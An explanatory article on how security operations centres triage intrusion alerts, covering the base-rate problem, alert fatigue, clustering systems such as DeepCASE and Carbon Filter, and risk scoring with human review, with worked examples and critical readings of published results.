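# AI clustering and prioritisation of security threats, with human review

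## Why can analysts not read every alert?

Security alert triage means deciding which warnings about a computer network point to an attack. Most large organisations run detection tools that monitor network traffic, log-ins and the behaviour of individual computers. When activity matches a rule or departs from a usual pattern, the tool issues an alert that it may be an attack. The team that receives the alerts, the security operations centre (SOC), cannot read them all. It uses software to discard some alerts, group others, rank the rest and sometimes respond before anyone has looked, and people review part of what the software does.

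A SOC may be part of the organisation it protects or an outside company that monitors many customers. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a SOC's main job as detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Larger teams divide this work into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), describes the usual scheme. Tier 1 analysts make the first decision on each alert, tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts reconstruct past attacks and hunt for intruders.

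### From a log entry to an analyst's screen

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual laptops and servers, where it records what programs do and can block them. Alerts from both go to a central log system called a SIEM (security information and event management), along with ordinary log records from firewalls and applications. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that the SIEM has to reconcile differences between these sources before it can compare their records, such as when one device labels an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", or when clocks are set to different time zones. The SIEM then applies rules across the combined data and shows the resulting alerts on a dashboard. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software runs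 playbooks, which are pre-written sequences of response steps such as quarantining a computer or revoking a password.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois from the centre's own logs. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker connected to a database server on which one username had no password. The network monitoring raised no alert. At 03:44 the attacker downloaded three files, and the server began probing other machines, 250 of them within five seconds. The probing matched a rule in Zeek, the centre's network monitor, and produced the first alert. The attack had set off 1,101 alerts by 07:11, when an analyst recognised it and cut the server off, almost three and a half hours after the first one. An hour later the team confirmed that one of the files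 was malicious.

The number of alerts helps explain the delay. Zeek produced 17,839 that day, and more than 16,000 of them had nothing to do with the break-in. It was also the middle of the night. NCSA staffs its SOC around the clock but has more people in during working hours. Across the attacks that Yang and colleagues could time to the hour, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. The attacker had also scanned the centre on five separate days about a month earlier, but the scans set off only five alerts, and analysts had little reason to pick them out.

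### Judging an alert and acting on it

At 07:11 the analyst judged that the activity was an attack, then quickly decided to block all access to and from the server. These two decisions can belong to different people. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a lead analyst at an outside provider says that his team monitors and notifies but has no authority to shut down a customer's communications, so the SOC judges whether there is an attack and leaves any action to the customer.

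The executive edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance treats SIEM and SOAR as separate engineering problems. A SIEM has to produce alerts only when something is wrong. A SOAR platform has to act only against real incidents, without interfering with normal activity or with the people responding. The guidance recommends getting the SIEM right before adding a SOAR platform, because errors in the alerts carry over into the automated actions.

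Those errors are either false positives, where harmless activity is judged malicious, or false negatives (misses), where malicious activity is judged harmless. The harm from either depends on the action that follows. A false positive that an analyst reads and closes takes up a few minutes, but one fed to a playbook can take a working computer off the network. Closing an alert is also an action. If software closes a real alert as harmless and no person sees it, the attacker carries on.

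### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that even a highly accurate classifier would not solve the problem of alert volume, because real attacks are a tiny share of what a detector examines. The false alarm rate therefore limits the system's usefulness more than the detection rate does.

Suppose a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a day, of which 10 (0.01%) belong to real attacks. A classifier catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It passes on 9.9 of the 10 real alerts, on average, and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Analysts therefore receive about 1,010 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general, if *b* is the share of alerts that are real, *d* the share of real alerts the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless alerts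 it flags, the chance that a flagged alert is real is

*d b* / (*d b* + *f* (1 − *b*)).

With these numbers, the result is 0.98%. Reviewing the 1,010 daily alerts at 30 minutes each would take about 505 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts.

| Real alerts caught | Harmless alerts flagged | Alerts passed on per day | Share that are real | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1,010 | 1% | 63 |
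| 100% | 1% | 1,010 | 1% | 63 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 110 | 9% | 7 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 20 | 50% | 1.2 |

Perfect detection changes almost nothing. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold reduces the work to little more than one person's day, though half of what that person reads is still harmless. The 30 minutes per alert is a weakly supported assumption, because Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that they knew of no model, proven in practice, for how long an alert takes to triage. At five minutes each, the alerts in the first row would still take more than ten shifts.

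The 0.01% comes from the NCSA study, which Ndichu and colleagues cite as evidence that the old problem persists in a modern SOC. Zeek produced 14,429,534 alerts there between December 2020 and July 2022, and Yang and colleagues tied 1,114 of them (0.008%, which rounds to 0.01%) to the three successful attacks in that period. The database break-in accounts for 1,101 of those alerts, a second attack for 12 and the third for one. Without the break-in, the share would be about one alert in 1.1 million.

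The worked example is easier than real conditions in one respect, because it supplies ten real alerts every day. At NCSA there were none on almost every day, and then 1,100 came from a single machine in one night, when the average was 0.14 per machine over four hours. An analyst reading those alerts one at a time would have to make 1,100 separate judgements. Grouping them by machine reduces this to one judgement about a very conspicuous group, which is much of the case for clustering.

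The study covers one organisation, NCSA, which has a nine-person SOC and a research network that it deliberately leaves open to outside collaborators. Yang and colleagues had only its network alerts, not those from endpoint software, and they do not expect their results to hold for every SOC. The 0.01% base rate also depends on counting only successful attacks as real. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, and including them would make the base rate thousands of times higher. An analyst can do very little about an automated scan that has already failed, so the narrow definition is probably right for estimating workload, though it would understate how much hostile traffic a network receives.

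False negatives are harder to count because they never appear in the queue. Yang and colleagues matched alerts against 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 and found that the network monitor had revealed seven. The other four came to light through account owners or other channels, such as a mailing list for network administrators. In most of these four, the attacker used a stolen account to take a small amount of data or send a few phishing emails. Better ranking would not have helped, because these attacks triggered no relevant alerts.

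### What the harmless alerts are

*99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi and colleagues, combines a survey of 20 practitioners with interviews of 21 in seven SOCs, most of them in the United Kingdom. The title comes from an analyst who told the interviewers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", which is one person's estimate. The more useful finding is that interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule matched exactly what its author wanted to find but the activity was legitimate. For instance, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run outdated Java.

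The distinction may also explain why two studies disagree. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed SOC staff who did not regard false positives as a major problem. In the later survey, 14 of the 20 people agreed that their tools frequently produce them. Staff who think of benign triggers as noise, and not as mistakes by the tool, could truthfully give either answer.

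Yang and colleagues later went through the alert types one by one with two of the centre's analysts and could show that 49% of the alerts from the later period were benign triggers. Hired security testers caused 2.7 million of these, failures in the monitor's own logging 2.6 million, and collaborators' websites hosted on the centre's machines 1.4 million. Although both analysts knew the network and the work took a great deal of manual effort, 24% of the alerts still had no established cause. These could include more benign triggers, failed attacks or, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, successful attacks that the team missed.

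Alert counts can mislead for a similar reason. NCSA averaged about 135,000 alerts a day up to August 2020 and 25,000 a day in the later period. Part of the fall came from better rules, but the earlier figure also includes a wave of botnet scanning. Zeek writes one summary alert when an attacker scans many machines. The researchers expanded those summaries to one alert per target, which raised the count from 14.4 million to 49.5 million for the same network activity. Uetz and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts from just six rules of a single tool at one company, in a week that included a simulated attack.

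Companies that sell detection products publish larger and rounder numbers. Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023) reports a survey of 2,000 analysts by the vendor Vectra AI, citing "thousands of daily security alerts" and a cost of $3.3 billion a year for manual triage in the United States. In another industry survey in Security Magazine, from 2022, 79% of respondents reported having more than 500 cloud alerts open on a given day, a measure of backlog rather than daily intake. These figures are self-reported, and Vectra AI has an interest in a large total. They are reasonable evidence that practitioners feel overloaded, but they don't reliably show by how much.

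### Alert fatigue

Analysts under this load experience alert fatigue, in which false alerts overwhelm them and they begin to miss real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues break alert fatigue into three quantities that a SOC could in principle track: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when one or more of these exceeds what the organisation can tolerate. They also describe how analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert or skimming by the severity label that the tool assigned. A patient attacker can go unnoticed among the alerts that analysts suppress or skim past.

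Most of the direct evidence is testimony. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of the 20 practitioners found the number of alerts from intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four disagreed. Their estimates of how many investigated alerts were real threats included one in 100 and 50 in 200. Interviewees also described pressures that have little to do with tiredness. Some SOCs grade analysts by how many tickets they close. Outside providers risk fines or embarrassment if they fail to report a real threat, so their analysts pass doubtful alerts to the customer, whose staff then have to deal with them. These interviews describe an earlier generation of tools, since only two of the 20 survey respondents used anything based on machine learning.

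Laboratory studies suggest that even well-rested analysts may also miss threats because real ones are so rare among the alerts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier studies in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. In one experiment from 2012, some participants trained on simulated alerts of which 52% were real threats, and others on a set with 12%. Both groups then judged a set with 32%. Those who had trained on the higher rate caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms. Even the lower rate is more than a thousand times what NCSA saw, so the size of the effect in a working SOC is unknown.

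In the field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 12 employees of one SOC assessed real alarms from their own network. They correctly distinguished true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, but if the recorded reason for closing an alert is often wrong, a colleague who checks the decision later has little reliable information to use.

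### Where software comes in

Some researchers would reduce the number of alerts by improving the detection rules that generate them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes much of the unnecessary workload to unspecific rules. It also repeats an earlier description of machine learning in the SOC as an "end of pipe" solution, meaning that it deals with waste that better rules would not have produced. As an example of a poor rule, one interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues about a retailer where every sale of a "drop table", apparently a folding side table, set off an alert for a database attack, because the same words form a command that deletes data.

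Uetz and colleagues reply, in effect, that tuning can't solve the whole problem because tools offer limited settings, staff lack the expertise, and some attacks look identical to ordinary work until someone adds context from elsewhere. The benign triggers at NCSA support this view, since most of the rules behind them were working as intended. Tuning can also add alerts, because each new rule written to make misses less likely lengthens the queue slightly. After an intruder used a stolen NCSA account to mine cryptocurrency unnoticed, the team wrote a new rule, which later caught an internal account doing the same.

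Software therefore works on alerts after the tools have produced them, and Ndichu and colleagues divide this work into four stages. Filtering removes alerts that are very probably harmless before they reach an analyst. Prioritisation orders the rest so that analysts see the most important ones first. Correlation groups alerts that share a cause or belong to the same attack. In assisted investigation, language models summarise the evidence, answer questions about it or draft a report. The stages overlap in practice, and early mistakes carry through because no later stage can recover an alert that the filter has removed. Few of the 87 studies at the core of the survey tested their methods in a working SOC.

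With a human in the loop, a system acts only after a person approves the action. The American retailer Target had, in effect, this arrangement before its customers' card data was stolen in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that its new detection tool found the malware and could have deleted it automatically, but the security staff had switched that function off, so deletion depended on a person. The SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it. Switching the function off was not unusual, because most SOCs feared that a false positive would disrupt the business. In the survey, 18 of the 20 respondents agreed that detection and first analysis need a human in the loop. Human approval protects against wrong actions only if the person examines the case, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough, can reduce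 approval to a formality.

With a human on the loop, the action runs at once, and a person watches and can stop or undo it. From 2020, NCSA used a router that discarded traffic from an outside address as soon as certain high-confidence rules fired. In the later period, the router handled 6.5 million alerts, 45% of the total, with nobody approving the individual blocks. The remaining alerts came to about 13,800 a day for nine people, or about 19 seconds per alert if all nine worked a full shift every day and did nothing else. Yang and colleagues say the router operates without human involvement, so it is an example of a human on the loop only to the extent that someone on the team checks the blocks and lifts the wrong ones. By their count, about 39% of the alerts the router handled were benign triggers, including scans by security firms that the centre itself had hired.

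## How does clustering turn many alerts into a few groups?

Clustering eases the time pressure on teams like NCSA's by giving analysts fewer alerts to examine. The software groups similar alerts, an analyst examines a few from each group, and the software applies the analyst's verdict to the rest. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) credits one form of this to Julisch, who showed that alerts with the same destination addresses, ports and signatures (the patterns that detection rules look for) can be reduced to a few general causes. For example, one misconfigured printer can set off thousands of alerts, and an analyst who identifies it as the cause can deal with them all together.

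### A worked example

Clustering software first turns each alert into features, usually numbers. It then uses a distance, which is a rule for measuring how different two alerts are, and an algorithm that groups alerts that are close together. Suppose a detection rule fires when a program repeatedly fails to log in, and the software records two features for each alert. The last column below gives the true cause, which is not part of the software's input.

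| Alert | Failed log-ins in a minute | Machines tried | True cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Backup job with an expired password |
| B | 3 | 1 | Backup job with an expired password |
| C | 3 | 2 | Backup job with an expired password |
| D | 4 | 2 | Backup job with an expired password |
| E | 5 | 3 | Intruder guessing passwords |
| F | 9 | 8 | New inventory tool with the wrong settings |

A simple measure of distance, called the L1 distance, adds up the differences between the features. A and B are 1 apart, while A and D are 2 + 1 = 3 apart.

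DBSCAN, a widely used density-based algorithm, has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of alerts. An alert is a core point if at least that many alerts, counting itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same group, and so does any other alert within the radius of one of them. DBSCAN labels the remaining alerts "noise" and leaves them ungrouped. With a radius of 1 and a minimum of three alerts, B is a core point because A and C are within the radius, and C is a core point because B and D are. A, B, C and D therefore form a group, while E and F stay ungrouped, so the analyst has three items to judge instead of six.

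A and D are 3 apart, but they share a group because B and C lie between them. A DBSCAN group can stretch much further than its radius through a chain of closely spaced points.

If the radius is 2, D also becomes a core point and E joins the group. The analyst now has only the group and F to judge, but opening one member of the group at random gives a one-in-five chance of seeing E. An analyst who opens any other member will see a backup job, label the group harmless and close the intruder's alert along with the rest. The algorithm has worked correctly, since E does resemble D on the two features it was given. A third feature, such as which account the program tried to use, might have kept them apart. F is harmless but would stay outside the group at either radius, because an outlier is an unusual alert and not necessarily a malicious one.

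### Repeated causes and connected attacks

The backup alerts belong together because the same event kept recurring, as with many of the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues describe. Alerts from different steps of one attack also belong together, even though they may look nothing alike.

*DEEPCASE* (Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a phishing email that leads someone to download malware. Detectors might raise four alerts: a link to a recently registered domain, a download from a server with a self-signed certificate, a compressed program file, and regular connections to an outside server. Each could have a harmless cause: a start-up launching a website, a developer running a test server, a software company compressing its programs, or a program checking for updates. Clustering by similarity would group each alert with harmless ones that look like it, and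 an analyst who closed those four groups would miss the whole attack. The link between the four alerts is that they occurred on one machine within a short time.

These two jobs match the filtering and correlation stages that Ndichu and colleagues distinguish. A grouping mistake during filtering can lead an analyst to dismiss a malicious alert, while one during correlation mostly wastes time by adding a harmless alert to an investigation.

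### DeepCASE: grouping alerts by what came before

DeepCASE groups alerts by the similarity of the events leading up to them. For each alert, it takes up to 10 earlier alerts from the same machine within the previous day. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, compresses these into 128 numbers. The network uses those numbers to give each earlier alert a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. It then uses the weighted alerts to predict what type of alert came next.

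DeepCASE trains a neural network to predict an alert from the alerts before it. The predicted alert has already occurred, so the prediction is useful only because training makes the network give more weight to the earlier alerts that help predict the later one. This step needs no labelled data. When a prediction is poor, DeepCASE adjusts the weights to make the alert that actually occurred as probable as possible. This adjustment raised the share of alerts that passed the system's confidence threshold from 86% to 92%. The rest go to an analyst.

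DeepCASE then adds up the weights for each type of earlier alert. In one example from van Ede and colleagues, three alerts about regular outside connections carry 97% of the weight and four about a cryptocurrency service carry 2%. The sequence therefore joins a group about outside connections. With equal weights, it would have joined a group that mixed the two types.

Finally, DBSCAN groups the sequences using the L1 distance, a radius of 0.1 and a minimum of five members. Because the weights in each sequence add up to 1, two sequences are within this radius if shifting at most 5% of the weight between alert types would make them identical. In the test data, 4,600 alerts about programs identifying themselves to websites in an unusual way fell into 19 groups. In one harmless group, little came before the alert except a similar oddity in the encrypted connection. In a malicious group, 44% of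 the weight was on alerts about an unknown program mining cryptocurrency.

#### The 90.53% reduction

The researchers tested DeepCASE on 10.5 million alerts, which they call security events, from 20 organisations over five months. The data came from Lastline, a security company that employed three of the ten authors during the research. One organisation supplied about 68% of the alerts and 82% of those marked as confirmed attacks in Lastline's data, so the test covers less variety than it would if all 20 had contributed equally.

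In the first month, DeepCASE sorted 94% of 2 million alerts into 1,642 groups. If analysts inspect 10 alerts from each group (16,420 in total) and all of the roughly 110,900 that fitted no group, they read about 127,300 alerts, 93.64% fewer than if they read everything. In the following months, 86.72% of alerts matched a group from the first month and took its label automatically. Van Ede and colleagues' main result, a 90.53% reduction in workload, also includes the work of inspecting samples from new groups and the alerts that still fitted no group.

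The remaining 9.47% comes to roughly 666,000 alerts, most of which fitted no group. That count excludes the alerts that DeepCASE itself classified as dangerous, about 164,000 in the top two of five risk levels. Four-fifths of these were actually informational, the lowest level. If analysts also opened all 164,000, the reduction would be about 88%.

The much cruder method of showing a repeated alert only once a day saves almost as much work as DeepCASE, but it underrates the risk of far more alerts. It cut the workload by 87.83% and rated 1.34% of alerts below their true risk, compared with less than 0.001% for DeepCASE. The attention weights provide a smaller benefit. With them, the clustering method could automatically classify 86.72% of the later alerts, compared with 80.59% without them.

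The figure of less than 0.001% is correct, but most of the alerts behind it could not have been rated too low. Of the 6.1 million that DeepCASE classified automatically, 5.4 million were already at the lowest level. The published results allow a breakdown by true risk:

| True risk level | Alerts classified automatically | Rated too low | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 5,400,782 | Not possible | n/a |
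| Low | 663,635 | 3 | 0.0005% |
| Medium | 18,640 | 32 | 0.17% |
| High | 3,446 | 4 | 0.12% |
| Attack | 12,878 | 8 | 0.06% |

For alerts of medium risk or above, the rate is 0.13%, which is still very low but about 160 times the headline figure. DeepCASE rated the eight attack alerts as high risk, so an analyst would probably have seen them. The 35 low- and medium-risk alerts that it rated informational are more worrying, because analysts would never have seen them. They included the first sign of a backdoor called Bladabindi on a machine with no earlier alerts, so DeepCASE had no context to compare.

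Ndichu and colleagues place DeepCASE in their strongest class of evidence, for methods validated with analysts in the loop. That seems generous, because the DeepCASE researchers only simulated the analysts. They looked up labels that security staff had already given the data, so the simulated analyst never made a mistake or got tired.

### Carbon Filter: grouping alerts by command line

Two years later, *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler feature on a much larger scale. Four of the six authors worked at Broadcom, which sells the endpoint software that produced the alerts. One Broadcom customer received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day, so methods that reconstruct a program's history before judging it were too slow.

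Carbon Filter groups alerts by comparing their command lines, the text instructions that started the programs. It converts each command line into a short digest, designed so that similar texts produce similar digests. In the paper's example, the digests of two commands that check whether a computer can reach google.com and microsoft.com are 23 apart, while the digest of a suspicious command is more than 370 from either. The system stops a group from growing once its radius passes 50. A month of data contained 102 million alerts with 33 million different command lines, which the system reduced to 763,000 digests and then to 16,299 groups. More than half of the alerts fell into 1,638 of those groups.

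An attacker can run a legitimate program with an ordinary-looking command, so Oliver and colleagues do not close an alert based on its command line alone. For each group, Carbon Filter records what is normal for 28 other features, including the user, the program's digital signature and whether it has gained extra privileges. It treats a new alert as false only if all of these are consistent with the rest of its group. It scores alerts that fit no group by how rare they are on the machine, in the organisation and across all customers.

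The team tested the system on alerts that two groups of company analysts had labelled. On the first set, it removed 82.5% of false alerts and no malicious ones. On the second, labelled by analysts who handle customers' alerts, it removed 84% of false alerts and 5.7% of malicious ones. The team claims in the paper's introduction that the system misclassifies 0.1% or less of malicious alerts, which is hard to reconcile with the second result.

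The perfect first result is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on only 32 malicious alerts. The labelled samples contained too many malicious alerts, so the team duplicated alerts until the proportions matched real traffic, which turned the 32 into 108. Finding no misses among 32 alerts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. The reported sixfold improvement in the ratio of malicious to false alerts does follow from the figures, but fewer than 1% of the alerts left in the first set were malicious, so the base-rate problem was only partly solved.

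### Updating groups as alerts arrive

DeepCASE and Carbon Filter form their first groups from a stored batch of alerts. In stream clustering, the groups change as alerts come in. *Stream Clustering Guided Supervised Learning for Classifying NIDS Alerts* (Vaarandi and Guerra-Manzanares, 2024) describes a system that ran in the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology, which has about 12,000 users.

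The system first merges alerts that come from the same rule and the same outside address within a minute of each other. Two such alerts at 22:52:03 and 22:52:04 become one item, and a third at 22:53:44 starts another. If a rule produces at least one item every 10 hours for 10 days, the system creates a cluster for that rule and treats its later items as routine. Items from any other rule are outliers for analysts to examine. The system deletes a cluster that has received no items for a week.

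Over 60 days this reduced 11.6 million alerts to 1.4 million merged items, of which 72,672 were outliers, or about 1,200 a day. Vaarandi and Guerra-Manzanares labelled the items and judged 20,952 to be important, of which the system had treated 195 (0.9%) as routine. However, 71.4% of the outliers were unimportant and made the queue longer. Most of those came from irregular scans for old weaknesses, which were too infrequent to count as routine. The researchers therefore added a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to sort the items again.

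The method assumes that frequent alerts matter little, which was mostly true at this university. But all 195 misses occurred after the first six days. At the later rate, about 18 would have occurred in those six days. A SOC that tried the system for a week could have concluded that it missed nothing.

### Linking alerts through shared users and addresses

More recent methods are designed to preserve the connections between alerts. The method in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues, 2025) is based on what analysts already do by hand. An analyst looking at failed log-ins will search for other alerts about the same user, and may find a successful log-in from a suspicious location. The address in that alert may then lead to further alerts.

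The software carries out these searches in advance. Each alert is a point in a graph, and a line connects it to the previous alert with the same username or address. The software then cuts every line between alerts more than a set time apart, and each connected piece that remains is a group. Two alerts with no feature in common can be in the same group if a third alert connects them. The SOC has to exclude shared values that are useless for grouping, such as the address of a server that half the company's traffic passes through.

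Eckhoff and colleagues tested the method on 2.7 million alerts from simulated attacks on a small company. On average, 81.6% of the alerts in a group belonged to the same attack step, compared with 30.4% when they grouped alerts by time alone. Almost all of that advantage came from one type of attack, in which data leaks out through requests for website addresses. Without that attack type, the scores were 99.9% and 95.7%. The researchers scored only the groups that contained real attacks. They also chose different time limits for different attack steps, from 3 to 100 seconds, whereas a SOC would have to choose its limits before it knew which attack was coming.

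Despite the graph, each group is meant to capture a single step of an attack. Linking the steps into a whole attack is a separate problem. Eckhoff and colleagues also trained a neural network to compare new groups with past incidents, so that analysts could see how others had handled similar ones. It worked reasonably well on two types of attack that produced groups of 15 to 100 alerts, although each test had only two matching examples. The comparison was very slow for groups of thousands of alerts, because the amount of computation grows with the product of the two group sizes.

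This kind of evidence is typical of correlation research. Almost all the representative studies that Ndichu and colleagues compare rely on public test data or simulation. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* instead models when alerts arrive to forecast busy periods when a SOC may need more staff, but it does not identify which alerts belong together.

### When the label is wrong

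An analyst can settle hundreds of alerts with one label, but the main danger is that a wrong label applies to all of them. At the 83% accuracy of the SOC employees in the field study described earlier, an analyst who judged 500 alerts separately would get about 85 wrong. If the 500 are in one group and do have the same cause, a single judgement is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. The expected number of errors is the same, but wrongly dismissing the group removes every warning of that kind, and the software repeats the mistake whenever a matching alert arrives.

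A careful analyst can also mislabel a group that contains a few exceptions. Suppose that a group of 500 alerts hides 2 malicious ones and the analyst opens 10 at random. In general, if a group has *N* alerts, *m* of them malicious, and the analyst opens *k*, the chance of seeing at least one malicious alert is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Here this comes to 1 − (490 × 489) / (500 × 499), or about 4%.

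| Alerts opened, out of 500 | Chance of seeing either malicious alert |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 19% |
| 147 | 50% |
| 388 | 95% |

The other 96% of the time, the analyst sees 10 harmless alerts and reasonably labels the group harmless. If 100 similar alerts then arrive each day in the same proportions, the software will close about 12 more malicious ones over the next month. Opening more alerts is a poor solution, because the analyst would have to read most of the group to have a good chance of finding a malicious one.

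In the first month, 238 of DeepCASE's 1,642 groups (14.5%) contained more than one risk level, and these mixed groups held a third of all the grouped alerts. Most mixtures were mild, such as low-risk alerts among informational ones. Van Ede and colleagues calculate that 10 samples per group give 97.76% confidence in the labels overall, but this counts every group equally, whatever its size. For the mixed groups alone, confidence was 84.52%, and reaching 99% would have taken 262 samples from each.

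#### Tighter groups and better samples

The most direct remedy is to tighten the groups, as the smaller radius did for alert E, but this creates more groups and leaves more alerts that fit nowhere. Oliver and colleagues tested limits from 30 to 70 for Carbon Filter and found that larger limits gave fewer groups, which are faster to search, but more variety within each one. They chose 50 as a compromise. A SOC that worries more about misses than speed could reasonably choose a lower limit.

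Analysts can also choose which alerts to open. In the worked example, E sits at the edge of its group, so an analyst would find it sooner by opening the members furthest from the centre than by picking at random. Carbon Filter does something similar automatically when it checks each alert against the 28 features of its group. Van Ede and colleagues assumed random samples, so their results don't measure how much starting at the edge would help. Starting at the edge can't help when a malicious alert sits in the middle of the group, which will happen if the software did not record the feature that makes the alert different.

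#### Splitting groups and expiring labels

When alerts sampled from one group have different risk levels, the software can split the group by using a smaller radius or adding a feature. Van Ede and colleagues recommend that a person inspect the entire group. This looks impractical on their own data, because the average mixed group had about 2,600 alerts and the largest had 280,000. Inspecting every mixed group would have meant reading nearly a third of the month's alerts. For their workload figures, they assume a quicker rule, under which the analyst gives the whole group the highest risk level found in the sample. This creates extra work but reduces misses if the sample contains one of the dangerous alerts.

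Carbon Filter treats a group as contaminated as soon as someone finds a malicious alert in it. It then stops assuming that new alerts matching the group are false and uses the rarity score to assess them instead. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but only after a customer or analyst has noticed the mistake.

Labels can also expire. The Tallinn system deletes a cluster after a week without new alerts, so its old label can't be applied to a later attack that happens to match. But a busy cluster is never deleted, and its label may be the one that most needs rechecking. A fixed expiry date or regular audits of closed alerts would force that check. Updating the software is not a substitute. When van Ede and colleagues updated DeepCASE daily, the share of alerts it could classify rose from 87% to 94%, but the gain came from adding new groups, not from retesting old labels.

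#### Attackers who imitate harmless groups

An attacker may try to make malicious activity resemble a group that analysts have already dismissed. Van Ede and colleagues simulated a crude version of this by inserting random alerts before real ones. It mostly backfired, because the altered sequences no longer fitted any group and DeepCASE passed more of them to an analyst. The share passed on rose from 20% with no insertions to 98% when random alerts replaced all the preceding alerts used as context. An attacker who knew the groups could disguise activity more effectively, but only where the same type of alert appeared in both a harmless and a malicious group, as it did for 6.32% of groups.

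Oliver and colleagues concede that Carbon Filter may struggle with attacks that arrive through a trusted supplier's software, as in the SolarWinds compromise, because they imitate almost every aspect of normal behaviour. Tighter groups and larger samples would do little against such an attack if none of the recorded features distinguished it from normal behaviour. The defender's best chance may be to detect a later step in the attack. The DeepCASE groups that an informed attacker could exploit often covered only one part of an attack, such as contact with an outside server, and a large upload of stolen data would be harder to disguise.

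## How is it decided which alerts a person sees?

Even after software has grouped the alerts, a SOC usually has more than its analysts can read, so it scores them and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the queue. Some SOCs also close every alert that scores below a cut-off without showing it to anyone, so the choice of cut-off matters as much as the ranking.

### Risk scores

The simplest score is the severity that a detection tool attaches to each alert. Severity is often fixed in the detection rule, whose author can't know whether it will fire on a test laptop or a payroll server. Ndichu and colleagues cite several studies of security operations centres (SOCs) that found severity inadequate on its own. They describe scores that combine severity with the importance of the machine or account (the asset), unusual behaviour by the user, and threat intelligence (information about the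 addresses, files and methods that known attackers use).

Here is an invented example:

| Alert | Severity (0–40) | Asset (0–20) | User behaviour (0–20) | Threat intelligence (0–20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware on an isolated test machine | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Outdated Java on an office laptop | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Payroll administrator logs in from a new country | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 65 |

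The combined score ranks the payroll log-in first, although it would come last on severity alone. The points are a matter of judgement, and a score of 65 does not mean a 65% chance of an attack. The score also mixes likelihood with harm. The payroll system's importance makes an attack more damaging, but it is weak evidence that this log-in is hostile.

Risk-based alerting adds up risk points over time for each user or machine, and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a limit. Several minor events on one machine can therefore trigger an alert even if none would have done so alone. Ndichu and colleagues note that product documentation reports large falls in alert volume but that peer-reviewed evaluations are scarce. They also doubt that an organisation without a reliable inventory of its machines would gain much from advanced scoring.

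A predictable ranking also helps attackers. *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management* (Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia, 2024) reviews research on attackers who choose methods that trigger only the kinds of alert analysts rarely reach. A SOC could make this riskier by reading a few randomly chosen low-ranked alerts.

### Learning from analysts' past decisions

A SOC can train a model on what its analysts did with earlier alerts instead of choosing the weights by hand. In 2021 Sophos AI, the research group of a company that monitors customers' networks, described a model that used more than 200 features and was trained on its analysts' labels. In a simulation on past alerts, the model removed 39.7% of false-positive incidents. The announcement gave no miss rate.

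A later Sophos system has run on live alerts. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a model that scores each alert by how analysts have recently treated similar ones. Two of the three worked at Sophos. The most influential feature is the investigation rate for that type of alert at that customer:

alerts of this type that analysts investigated / alerts of this type that analysts resolved.

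If analysts resolved 40 "unfamiliar sign-in" alerts in a week and investigated 6, the investigation rate is 15%. AACT calculates this rate over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, both for one customer and across all customers. It does the same for each user, machine or address named in the alert and keeps the highest rate. Other features include how long ago this type of alert last appeared. The address itself is not a feature, so AACT does not need retraining when an address involved in an attack becomes harmless again.

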